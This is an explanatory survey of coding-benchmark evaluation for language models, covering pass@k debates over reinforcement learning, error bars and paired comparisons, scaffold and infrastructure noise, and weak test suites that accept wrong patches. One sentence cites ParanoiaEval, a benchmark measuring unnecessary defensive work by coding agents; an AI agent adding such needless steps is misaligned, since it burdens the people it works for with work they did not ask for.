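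Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They compared trained models with the same models before this training, called base models, and found that the pass@k curves crossed. The trained model was ahead at small k, but the base model caught up and overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. One of their training runs, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave these results on a held-out set of competition mathematics:

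| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code. Of about 50 LiveCodeBench tasks that they list individually, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20. The two models had 19 solved tasks in common, so training gained one task and lost four. On two mathematics problems they examined, the base model was also fairly likely to produce the trained model's answers. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model favour solutions it could already produce and lose some others. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

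Not all of their results fit that conclusion. When they compared six training algorithms at 150 steps or a similarly early stage, three of the trained models still scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 on the same held-out set (69.2%, 69.2% and 69.7%, against 69.1%).

One objection is that success at a very large k may just be luck. Dragoi and colleagues tested a base model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and with 8,192 samples per problem it got every one right. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Of 25 very hard problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. They also argued that lucky passes are less of a concern in code than in mathematics, because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. That is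 true of random guesses, but many wrong programs that pass are almost correct. Stroebl and colleagues describe a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Other researchers found cases in which training did seem to add something. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77, and the gap widened as k grew. On mathematics problems without the tool, both models solved 84.

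Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that both sides are right about different kinds of task. But the trained model gained only five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time if the two models were equally good. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve it.

The training method may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that curriculum training, which controls problem difficulty, often improved scores at both small and large k, while ordinary training gave less stable results at k = 256. Several of those comparisons used mathematics exams with 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

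Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossings were real. The points on a pass@k curve all come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang required evidence that the trained model was ahead at one k and behind at a larger one, after accounting for all the values of k tested. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing several models.

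A limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossing. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that the limit cuts off counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model lost 31% of its answers this way, its trained version lost 12%, and the curves didn't cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the losses fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the curves crossed.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new problems with the longer limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 samples. The two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and drew up to 4,096 samples per problem. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and stayed behind.

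So some crossings are real, but they are not universal. All of these studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the much larger models at the top of the leaderboards. Milletarì and Kundu's November 2026 comparison, on about 500 business tasks for agents, shows a milder version of the pattern. Reinforcement learning raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. At k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the trained and original models were nearly level. But the trained model's estimated pass^k was higher, so it had become more consistent without clearly solving more tasks.

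The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 200 tries to solving it every time has improved a lot if ability means solving the problem reliably, but has learned nothing new if ability means having any chance of success. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the second definition fails at the extreme, since even random text would contain a correct answer given enough attempts.

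Yang's results also suggest that "concentrating" is too simple a description. A base model solved each of two exam problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Of the problems that base models had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts and that trained models could still solve, most became several times easier. The losses at large k came from 2–3% of the problems that the base models had solved, on which the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer.

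When k is large, those few losses count for more than the many gains. Raising a problem's success probability from 0.01 to 0.07 increases its pass@256 only from 0.92 to nearly 1, while lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts pass@256 to 0.025.

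## How much uncertainty a pass rate carries

One model can score higher than another without being better. The tasks may happen to suit it, its samples may have been lucky, or its evaluators may have given it better tools or more memory. Published error bars usually cover only one or two of these sources of variation, and no published error bars account for tests that pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

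### The choice of tasks

Few people care about HumanEval's 164 functions for their own sake, because the functions stand in for short Python tasks in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. If a model passes a share $p$ of $N$ tasks, with one sample per task, the standard error of its score is

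$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This is the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on the whole population. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

| Score | Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 164 | 2.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| 80% | 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 50% | 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points |

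Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that solves 49 of 50 tasks gets an interval that extends to 101.9%, and one that solves all 50 gets an interval of zero width.

The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller accounts for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for each pair of questions about the same passage: the product of their scores' differences from the average. If the model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench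 come from only 12 projects, so the same correction matters for conclusions about other projects.

### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

Suppose a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and evaluators draw $K$ samples per task. The variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, then has two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{N}\left[\text{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\text{average of }p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right]$$

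A pass rate is uncertain because tasks differ in difficulty and because a model's samples for the same task vary by chance. Increasing the number of samples per task, $K$, reduces only the second source of uncertainty. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and another always solves half of them and never solves the rest. With one sample per task, both scores have a standard error of 5 points. With 100 samples per task, the standard error falls to 0.5 points for the first model and stays at 5 for the second.

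The small number of tasks is a serious limitation of Real-SWE, a benchmark built on private company codebases. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 runs, in which eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted ten tasks eight times each. Scores ranged from 16.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, each based on 80 runs. If all ten tasks were equally hard for Fable 5.1, its 95% interval would be about ±11 points. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the interval would be about ±30 points, and the seven extra runs per task would have added no information. An even spread of difficulty would give about ±20 points.

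Milletarì and Kundu show the size of this error in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task. The standard error was 2.5 points when they treated the 400 runs as independent, but 7.3 points when they accounted for which runs belonged to the same task. Their framework has three levels (runs, tasks and groups of tasks such as business scenarios) and carries the uncertainty from each level up to the next. It assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that runs of the same task are independent. Adding runs does not correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks in the benchmark.

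The right error bar depends on what would change if someone repeated the evaluation. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times each and succeeded in 19.5% of the 512 runs. Over two such sessions, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. Repeating the evaluation on the same tasks would give a standard error of 1.0 point, because most tasks had the same outcome every time. Treating the 512 runs as independent gives 1.75 points. If the repeat also used new tasks, the same figures imply a standard error of about 3 points.

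Some leaderboards publish only the run-to-run uncertainty, which is the smallest of these quantities. DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, runs each configuration four times and, according to the research group Epoch AI, reports a run-to-run confidence interval. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for leaving out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Such an interval is enough only if readers care about performance on those exact tasks, as they would for a set of famous open problems.

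### How much identical runs differ

The pass rate from a single run can be misleading, even on a fixed set of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

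Setting the temperature to 0 did not stop results from varying between runs. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change a token, and an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one example at temperature 0, two runs on a Django task produced the same first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file, put its new method in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

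Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures are for repeated runs on the same 500 tasks and do not include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

A team with a single task of its own faces much more variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

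### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models attempt different tasks, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$. If they attempt the same tasks, some of the variation cancels, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference on each task.

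With one sample per task, only the tasks on which the models disagree contribute to the difference. Let $a$ be the share that only model A solves and $b$ the share that only model B solves. The score difference is $a-b$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose model A solves 422 of 500 tasks and model B solves 400, a difference of 4.4 points. Without pairing, the 95% interval on the difference is ±4.7 points, so the two could be equally good. If A alone solved 61 tasks and B alone solved 39, the paired interval is ±3.9 points, which excludes zero.

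Even a paired comparison can't distinguish a very small lead from chance. The top two models on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved 485 and 482 tasks. The evidence for the leader would be strongest if it had solved every task the runner-up did, plus three more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all three tasks on which they differed would favor the same model a quarter of the time.

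Extra runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Averaging several runs removes luck in the samples, and pairing removes the difficulty that the models share. What remains is variation in how much better one model is from task to task, which can be small for similar models. Wang estimates what this does for two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval:

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
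|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample per task | 11 points |
| Paired, one sample per task | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many samples | 2–4 points |

Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one prediction per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive versions of each model raised it to 3.5 standard errors. With enough samples, even a tiny but consistent difference becomes statistically significant, so a significant improvement may still be too small to matter.

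A paired comparison requires both models' results on each task, which many model announcements leave out. When those results are missing, Wang's rule of thumb is that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

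When evaluators run each task several times, a paired analysis must also keep those runs together. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, has 200 pairs of tasks with three runs under each condition. Its intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of pairs from the original 200, with replacement, and recalculates the result. Each drawn pair includes all its runs, so repeated runs do not count as extra tasks.

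### How many tasks a comparison needs

The power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks required. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, it becomes

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference and $V$ is the variance of the difference on one task. Suppose that two models score near 50%, that each attempts separate tasks once, and that the true difference is 5 points. Each model contributes a variance of about 0.25, so $V$ is 0.5 and each model needs about 1,570 tasks. If the models share tasks and disagree on a fifth of them, $V$ is $0.2-0.05^2$, or 0.1975, and about 620 tasks are enough.

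Both figures assume independent tasks and depend heavily on the other inputs. For models near 90%, the unpaired comparison needs about 560 tasks for each model. The paired comparison needs about 310 if the models disagree on a tenth of the shared tasks. If they disagree on a fifth, a paired comparison needs about 3,900 tasks to detect a 2-point difference, far more than SWE-Bench Pro has. With the same rate of disagreement on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest difference it can detect 80% of the time is about 5.6 points.

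Taking more samples per task can partly make up for having too few tasks. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one sample per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Error bars for pass@k and the Bayesian alternative

The usual estimate of pass@k has its own sampling error, for which Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula. The error depends on how far the groups of $k$ samples overlap. Two groups with $j$ samples in common contain $2k-j$ different samples, so both consist entirely of failures with probability $q^{2k-j}$, where $q=1-p$. Averaging over all the possible overlaps gives the variance for one task:

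$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\binom{n-k}{k-j}\left(q^{2k-j}-q^{2k}\right)$$

For a task with $p=0.3$, ten samples and $k=5$, the true pass@5 is 0.832 and the standard error of the estimate is 0.21. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the standard error to 0.021. Replacing $q$ with $p$ in the formula gives the variance for pass^k. Researchers can use the formula instead of simulating the error, but they need the true $p$. If they substitute the observed pass rate and no sample passed, the estimated error is zero, even though the model may be able to solve the task.

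Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, avoid this with a Bayesian method. Before seeing any results, they treat every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $c$ passes in $n$ samples, the estimate for a task is

$$m=\frac{c+1}{n+2},\qquad\text{with standard deviation}\quad\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}$$

If none of a model's ten samples for a task pass, the Bayesian estimate of its pass rate is 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. Averaging over tasks gives a benchmark score and a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the starting assumption is right. The method also handles partial credit and can use results from an older version of a model as the starting assumption.

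With the uniform starting assumption, the method ranks models in the same order as their plain averages but pulls their scores toward 50%. A model that passes 90% of its tasks with one sample each gets an estimate of 63%. With 80 samples per task, the same pass rate gives 89%. The assumption fits poorly when a model solves most tasks either almost always or almost never. The interval covers only random variation in the samples on a fixed set of tasks, so it does not replace the hierarchical calculation.

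Hariri and colleagues tested the method on 11 models and four mathematics competitions. On one competition, the method's ranking of the models settled after about 44 samples per problem on average, compared with about 70 for pass@k. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. But they judged every method against the ranking by average accuracy after 80 samples, which favours a method that estimates average accuracy. The results are therefore evidence only against using pass@k as a substitute for pass@1.

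### Scaffolds, settings and machines

None of these intervals covers a change in how evaluators run the model. Such a change can shift every run in the same direction, so adding tasks or samples doesn't average it out.

The scaffold often matters most. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models scored between 4 and 25 percentage points higher in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Three of them had these scores:

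| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Mini scores higher than nano in Terminus-2 and lower in Codex CLI, but both gaps are too small to establish that the order changed. The difference is clearer in their gaps to the full-size model, which are 12 to 13 points in Terminus-2 and only 3 to 4 in Codex CLI.

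Bjarnason and colleagues found an even larger gap for Devstral-2, an open coding model, which solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 34.9% in another. HarnessTax, a study that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarise, found that the scaffold affected cost far more than it affected success. But its samples had only 30 tasks each, and on one sample the best combination succeeded in 97.8% of attempts, which left little room for improvement.

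The service that hosts a model can also change its score. Epoch AI tested the open model GPT-OSS 120B on a set of science questions at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The intermediary service never passed the setting to one provider, so the model performed the same at all three levels with that provider. Other providers cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy, and the test counted those errors as wrong answers.

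A coding agent's pass rate also depends on the machine it runs on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits. When the recommended memory and processing power were a strict maximum, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. With no limit, they ended 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

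Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount removed most of the errors but did not significantly change the score, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further reduced errors by only 1.6 points but increased the score by almost 4, because agents could now install large software packages and run heavier programs. A generous limit therefore makes some tasks easier. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the memory increased the score by only 1.54 points.

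Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that fail because of infrastructure problems. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model passed 8 of the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3, and another 8 runs failed because of the harness. Excluding those 8 runs gives a score of 12.1%, and counting them as failures gives 10.8%.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic coding benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

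## Tests that accept wrong programs

Most functions accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so passing a finite set of tests is only evidence that a program is correct. HumanEval/58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, discuss a wrong answer from ChatGPT that amounts to this:

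```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function sorts the shared elements and then puts them back into a set, which doesn't keep them in order. It passes HumanEval's tests by luck. The standard version of Python usually places whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in the right order. But 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first, so if both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns 8, 1, 6.

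More tests give stronger evidence that a program is correct, but how much they help depends on what share of inputs a bug affects. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, seven random tests will all miss it 93% of the time, while 764 will all miss it about once in 2,000 times. Even 764 random tests will almost certainly miss a bug that affects one input in a million, so someone has to write a test that targets it.

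### Adding inputs to HumanEval

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which adds such tests automatically. For each HumanEval task, EvalPlus first gives ChatGPT the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to generate difficult new ones. Three different prompts produce about 30 of these seed inputs. A language model is useful at this stage because some inputs must meet a condition that random data rarely meets, such as being a palindrome. But using the model to produce thousands of inputs would be too slow and expensive.

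The next step, type-aware mutation, takes little compute. The system picks an input and makes a small change that suits its data type. It raises or lowers a whole number by one, and it removes, repeats or alters an item in a list. For example, it could turn [6, 8, 1] into [6, 9, 1] or [6, 8, 1, 8]. It adds valid results to the pool, where they can be mutated again, until the task has about 1,000 new inputs. To keep out meaningless inputs, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions such as `assert n > 0` for 83 of the 164 tasks.

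EvalPlus then runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares their outputs. This means nobody has to work out the expected answers by hand, but the reference solution has to be correct. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%) and rewrote the whole set. One of the defective solutions, a date checker, rejected the 31st of every month because its author had left out a pair of brackets.

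The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task, about 80 times as many as the original. An optional last step saves time by keeping only a small set of tests that still runs the same branches of the reference solution, catches the same deliberately broken copies of it, and rejects the same wrong programs from other models. This leaves about 16 tests per task.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost every score fell. GPT-4 went from 88.4% to 76.2%. In relative terms, the largest drop was 28.9%, at pass@100, and the largest at pass@1 with random sampling was 19.3%. A larger k gives wrong programs more chances to pass, but it also gives strong models more chances to write a correct one. CodeLlama-34B's score, for example, fell by 17% at pass@1 and by only 6% at pass@100.

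Some models also changed rank. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, had tied with ChatGPT at 73.2% and now led by 64.6% to 63.4%. That lead is two tasks out of 164, so it is weak evidence that WizardCoder was better.

Later benchmarks have also accepted wrong programs. On *OJBench* (2025), a set of competition problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew. Even established contest sites accept some wrong programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes an audit of 20,375 submissions that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The agents wrote new tests from the problem statement and one human solution, without seeing the official tests. The audit listed 589 of the submissions as buggy.

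### Coverage and mutation score

The number of tests is a poor measure of a suite's strength because a thousand similar inputs may all check the same thing. Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is stricter, requiring tests to exercise both outcomes of each condition.

Mutation score measures how well tests detect bugs. Researchers make many copies of a correct program, each with one small change meant to introduce a bug, and calculate the share of these "mutants" that fail at least one test. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) leaves out mutants that behave exactly like the original, since they pass every test the original passes.

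Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, but delivers free to members and on orders of at least 50:

```python
def delivery(total, member):
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Two tests check that a non-member pays nothing on an order of 80 and 5 on an order of 20. Together they run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. Here is how they do on six mutants:

| Change to the program | Do the two tests catch it? |
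|---|---|
| `or` becomes `and` | Yes |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Yes |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | Yes |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | No |
| `>= 50` becomes `>= 51` | No |
| `member or` disappears | No |

The mutation score is 50%. Testing a non-member's order of exactly 50 catches the fourth and fifth mutants, and testing a member's order of 20 catches the last.

Coverage misses these bugs because a test can run a line without checking what it does. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original HumanEval tests and 76.2% on the full HumanEval+ suite. On a reduced suite with only enough extra tests to preserve branch coverage, it scored 86.0%. It scored 82.9% when the extra tests were chosen to catch mutants, and 78.7% when they were chosen to reject other models' wrong programs. For the smaller models, choosing tests by coverage and by mutants worked about equally well.

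A perfect mutation score doesn't guarantee a strong suite either, because the score depends on which bugs the researchers plant. A program that wrongly charges non-members 20 on orders above 1,000 would pass all four delivery tests, since none of the six mutants resembles it.

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in the gold patches of SWE-bench Verified, both by applying 32 fixed rules, such as swapping `and` and `or`, and by asking a language model for plausible but slightly wrong versions of the fix. Bugs from the fixed rules passed the official tests on only 50 of the 500 tasks, while the model's versions passed on 380. Overall, the tests for 77% of tasks accepted at least one altered fix. The researchers relied partly on a language model to try to filter out harmless alterations.

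They also studied 77 of the affected tasks by hand. The most common weakness, in 43 tasks, was that the tests tried too few inputs. In 15, the tests skipped one of the code paths the fix had changed, and in 13 they ran the right code but checked too little of the result. For example, one Django fix was supposed to produce `Page` objects, but the test converted the results to plain lists before checking them.

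A high mutation score is also worthless if the tests reject correct programs, since a test that always fails catches every mutant. Before calculating the score, *TestSuiteBench* (2026) therefore removes tests that the reference program fails, and it separately reports the share of tests that the reference passes. How well mutation scores predict the detection of real bugs is also uncertain. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) cites earlier research in which the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection weakened sharply once researchers controlled for suite size.

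### Strengthening the tests of whole codebases

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests were checking their own fixes and had no reason to anticipate every way someone else's fix might be wrong. EvalPlus can't easily add the missing tests, because a new test for a large codebase has to go in the right file and import the right components.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to write new tests. The model receives the issue, the original tests and a list of the project's files, then chooses where a new test belongs by selecting a file, a function or class within it, and finally particular lines. It makes 61 separate attempts per task to write tests for that location. The system runs these tests on the gold patch and on coding agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been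 inadequate.

In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn must handle missing data. The original test leaves out values from both x and y. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists no longer had the same length. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one with a value missing only from x.

The new tests exposed 170 wrong patches in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and 92 in SWE-bench Verified. The harness also caused false passes because it misread test results that ran over two lines in the log. For one Django test, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Correcting this exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. The two groups overlap, so the totals are 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. Of the 169 in Verified, 77 were found only by correcting the harness.

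UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. A year later, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found them in 251, using a stronger model, GPT-5, and a more aggressive two-stage method.

In the first stage, GPT-5 receives the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes tests for unusual cases. It then reviews them for requirements that only the gold patch would meet. In one task from astropy, it replaced a check for an exact error message with a check for a few essential words. Next, the system finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that the suite doesn't run.

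In the second stage, GPT-5 writes up to two mutants per task, which are patches meant to be wrong but still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether each patch behaves differently from the gold patch. If a wrong patch passes the strengthened suite, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent patch fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

Another astropy task concerns a file format in which "NO", in any capitalization, marks a missing value. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it still passed the original tests.

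The initial tests alone rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that the suite had not run raised this only to 198, while the mutants raised it to 251. In all, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the leaderboard's top 30 agents.

The researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. In one Django task, the "Save as new" button should have required permission to add records instead of permission to change them. An agent's patch required both, so the button stayed hidden from users who could only add records.

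Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. In a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved, SWE-ABS found 97 where it rejected patches that the benchmark's own tests had accepted.

### What happens to the rankings

UTBoost's corrections changed 18 of 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on Verified. Most of the changes were small, and no agent on Lite moved more than three places. Amazon's agent had led another agent, devlo, by 55.0% to 54.2% at the top of Verified, but the corrections left them tied at 53.6%.

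SWE-ABS changed the rank of all 30 agents. The leader, TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, moved up to first even though its score dropped from 77.4% to 65.4%.

Much of this reordering is among agents that were nearly tied. The original scores of the 30 agents were all within 8.4 points of each other, and the new first and fifth places are 16 tasks apart, a gap that the choice of tasks alone could produce. Some differences are harder to attribute to chance. An older TRAE entry lost 23% of its accepted patches and fell from 7th to 18th, while OpenHands with GPT-5 lost 15% and rose from 20th to 11th. But these are extreme cases picked from the 30, so the true difference is probably smaller.

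Yu, Cao and colleagues also compared 29 models that all used the same minimal scaffold and originally scored between 8.0% and 74.4%. The top model stayed first, and no model moved more than three places. Weak tests therefore overstated these models' abilities but hardly affected the order of models whose scores were far apart.

### Do the added tests ask for too much?

All these counts treat a patch as wrong if it fails an added test. But the gold patch is only one way to resolve an issue, and a test based on it may require behavior that the issue doesn't specify.

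Despite its safeguards, SWE-ABS added over-strict tests, which the researchers found in 53 of the 500 tasks when they inspected the new tests by hand. One of these tasks concerned the testing tool pytest, which crashed when it tried to display a certain kind of data. The developers' fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and an added test rejected anything longer, although the issue didn't mention length. The researchers removed or loosened such requirements before calculating their final results. If they had left out the 53 tasks instead, the number of rejected patches would have been 1,683, or 15.2%.

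That correction depends on the researchers' own judgement, and some of the remaining cases are debatable. The paper's main example is a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text, but 25 accepted patches don't, and they all fail an added test that uses a number as the password. The conversion is sensible because the other program accepts only text, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A maintainer might call the failure a bug or decide that numeric passwords don't need to be supported.

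*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) uses a method called PatchDiff, which generates tests on which an accepted patch and the gold patch behave differently. According to Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, only 28.6% of the differing patches reviewed in that study were demonstrably wrong, and most could not be judged right or wrong.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), which prepares tasks for training coding agents, suggests treating two kinds of unstated requirement differently. If a test checks behaviour that users would legitimately expect but the issue doesn't mention, the issue needs rewriting. If the test requires the gold patch's particular implementation, the task should be removed. In both cases, it would be unfair to mark down a patch written before anyone stated the requirement.

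Yao and colleagues try to avoid the problem by starting from the task's wording. Their system, TestJack, uses a GPT-5.5 agent that lists the requirements in the prompt, looks for any that an accepted patch may violate, and writes a test for each. The gold patch must pass each test. A second agent then checks each test against the prompt alone and discards any test that requires something the prompt doesn't.

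The share of accepted SWE-bench Verified patches that fail depends heavily on who writes the tests:

| Added tests | Accepted patches | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 11,041 from 30 agents | 105 (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out the 53 tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1,683 (15.2%) |
| SWE-ABS, after correcting the 53 tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| TestJack | 805 from GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 (7.6%) |

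TestJack's lower figure may reflect its stricter standard of proof, the newer model it examined, or both. That figure doesn't show that false passes are rare on other benchmarks. TestJack rejected 29.2% of accepted patches on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of inherited tests. Across five benchmarks, it rejected 1,545 of 4,487 accepted patches, or 34.4%.

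The methods also differ in which patches they reject. Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, where it rejected 248 patches. TestJack's full audit had rejected 1,265 patches on the same benchmarks, including only about half of those 248. A version of TestJack that reuses tests from one patch on others also matched the full audit on only about half of its rejections. False passes are clearly common, but none of these percentages measures them precisely.

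If even 7.6% of passes were false, about 37 of Claude Opus 5's 485 passes on SWE-bench Verified would be false, far more than the number of passes separating the top models.

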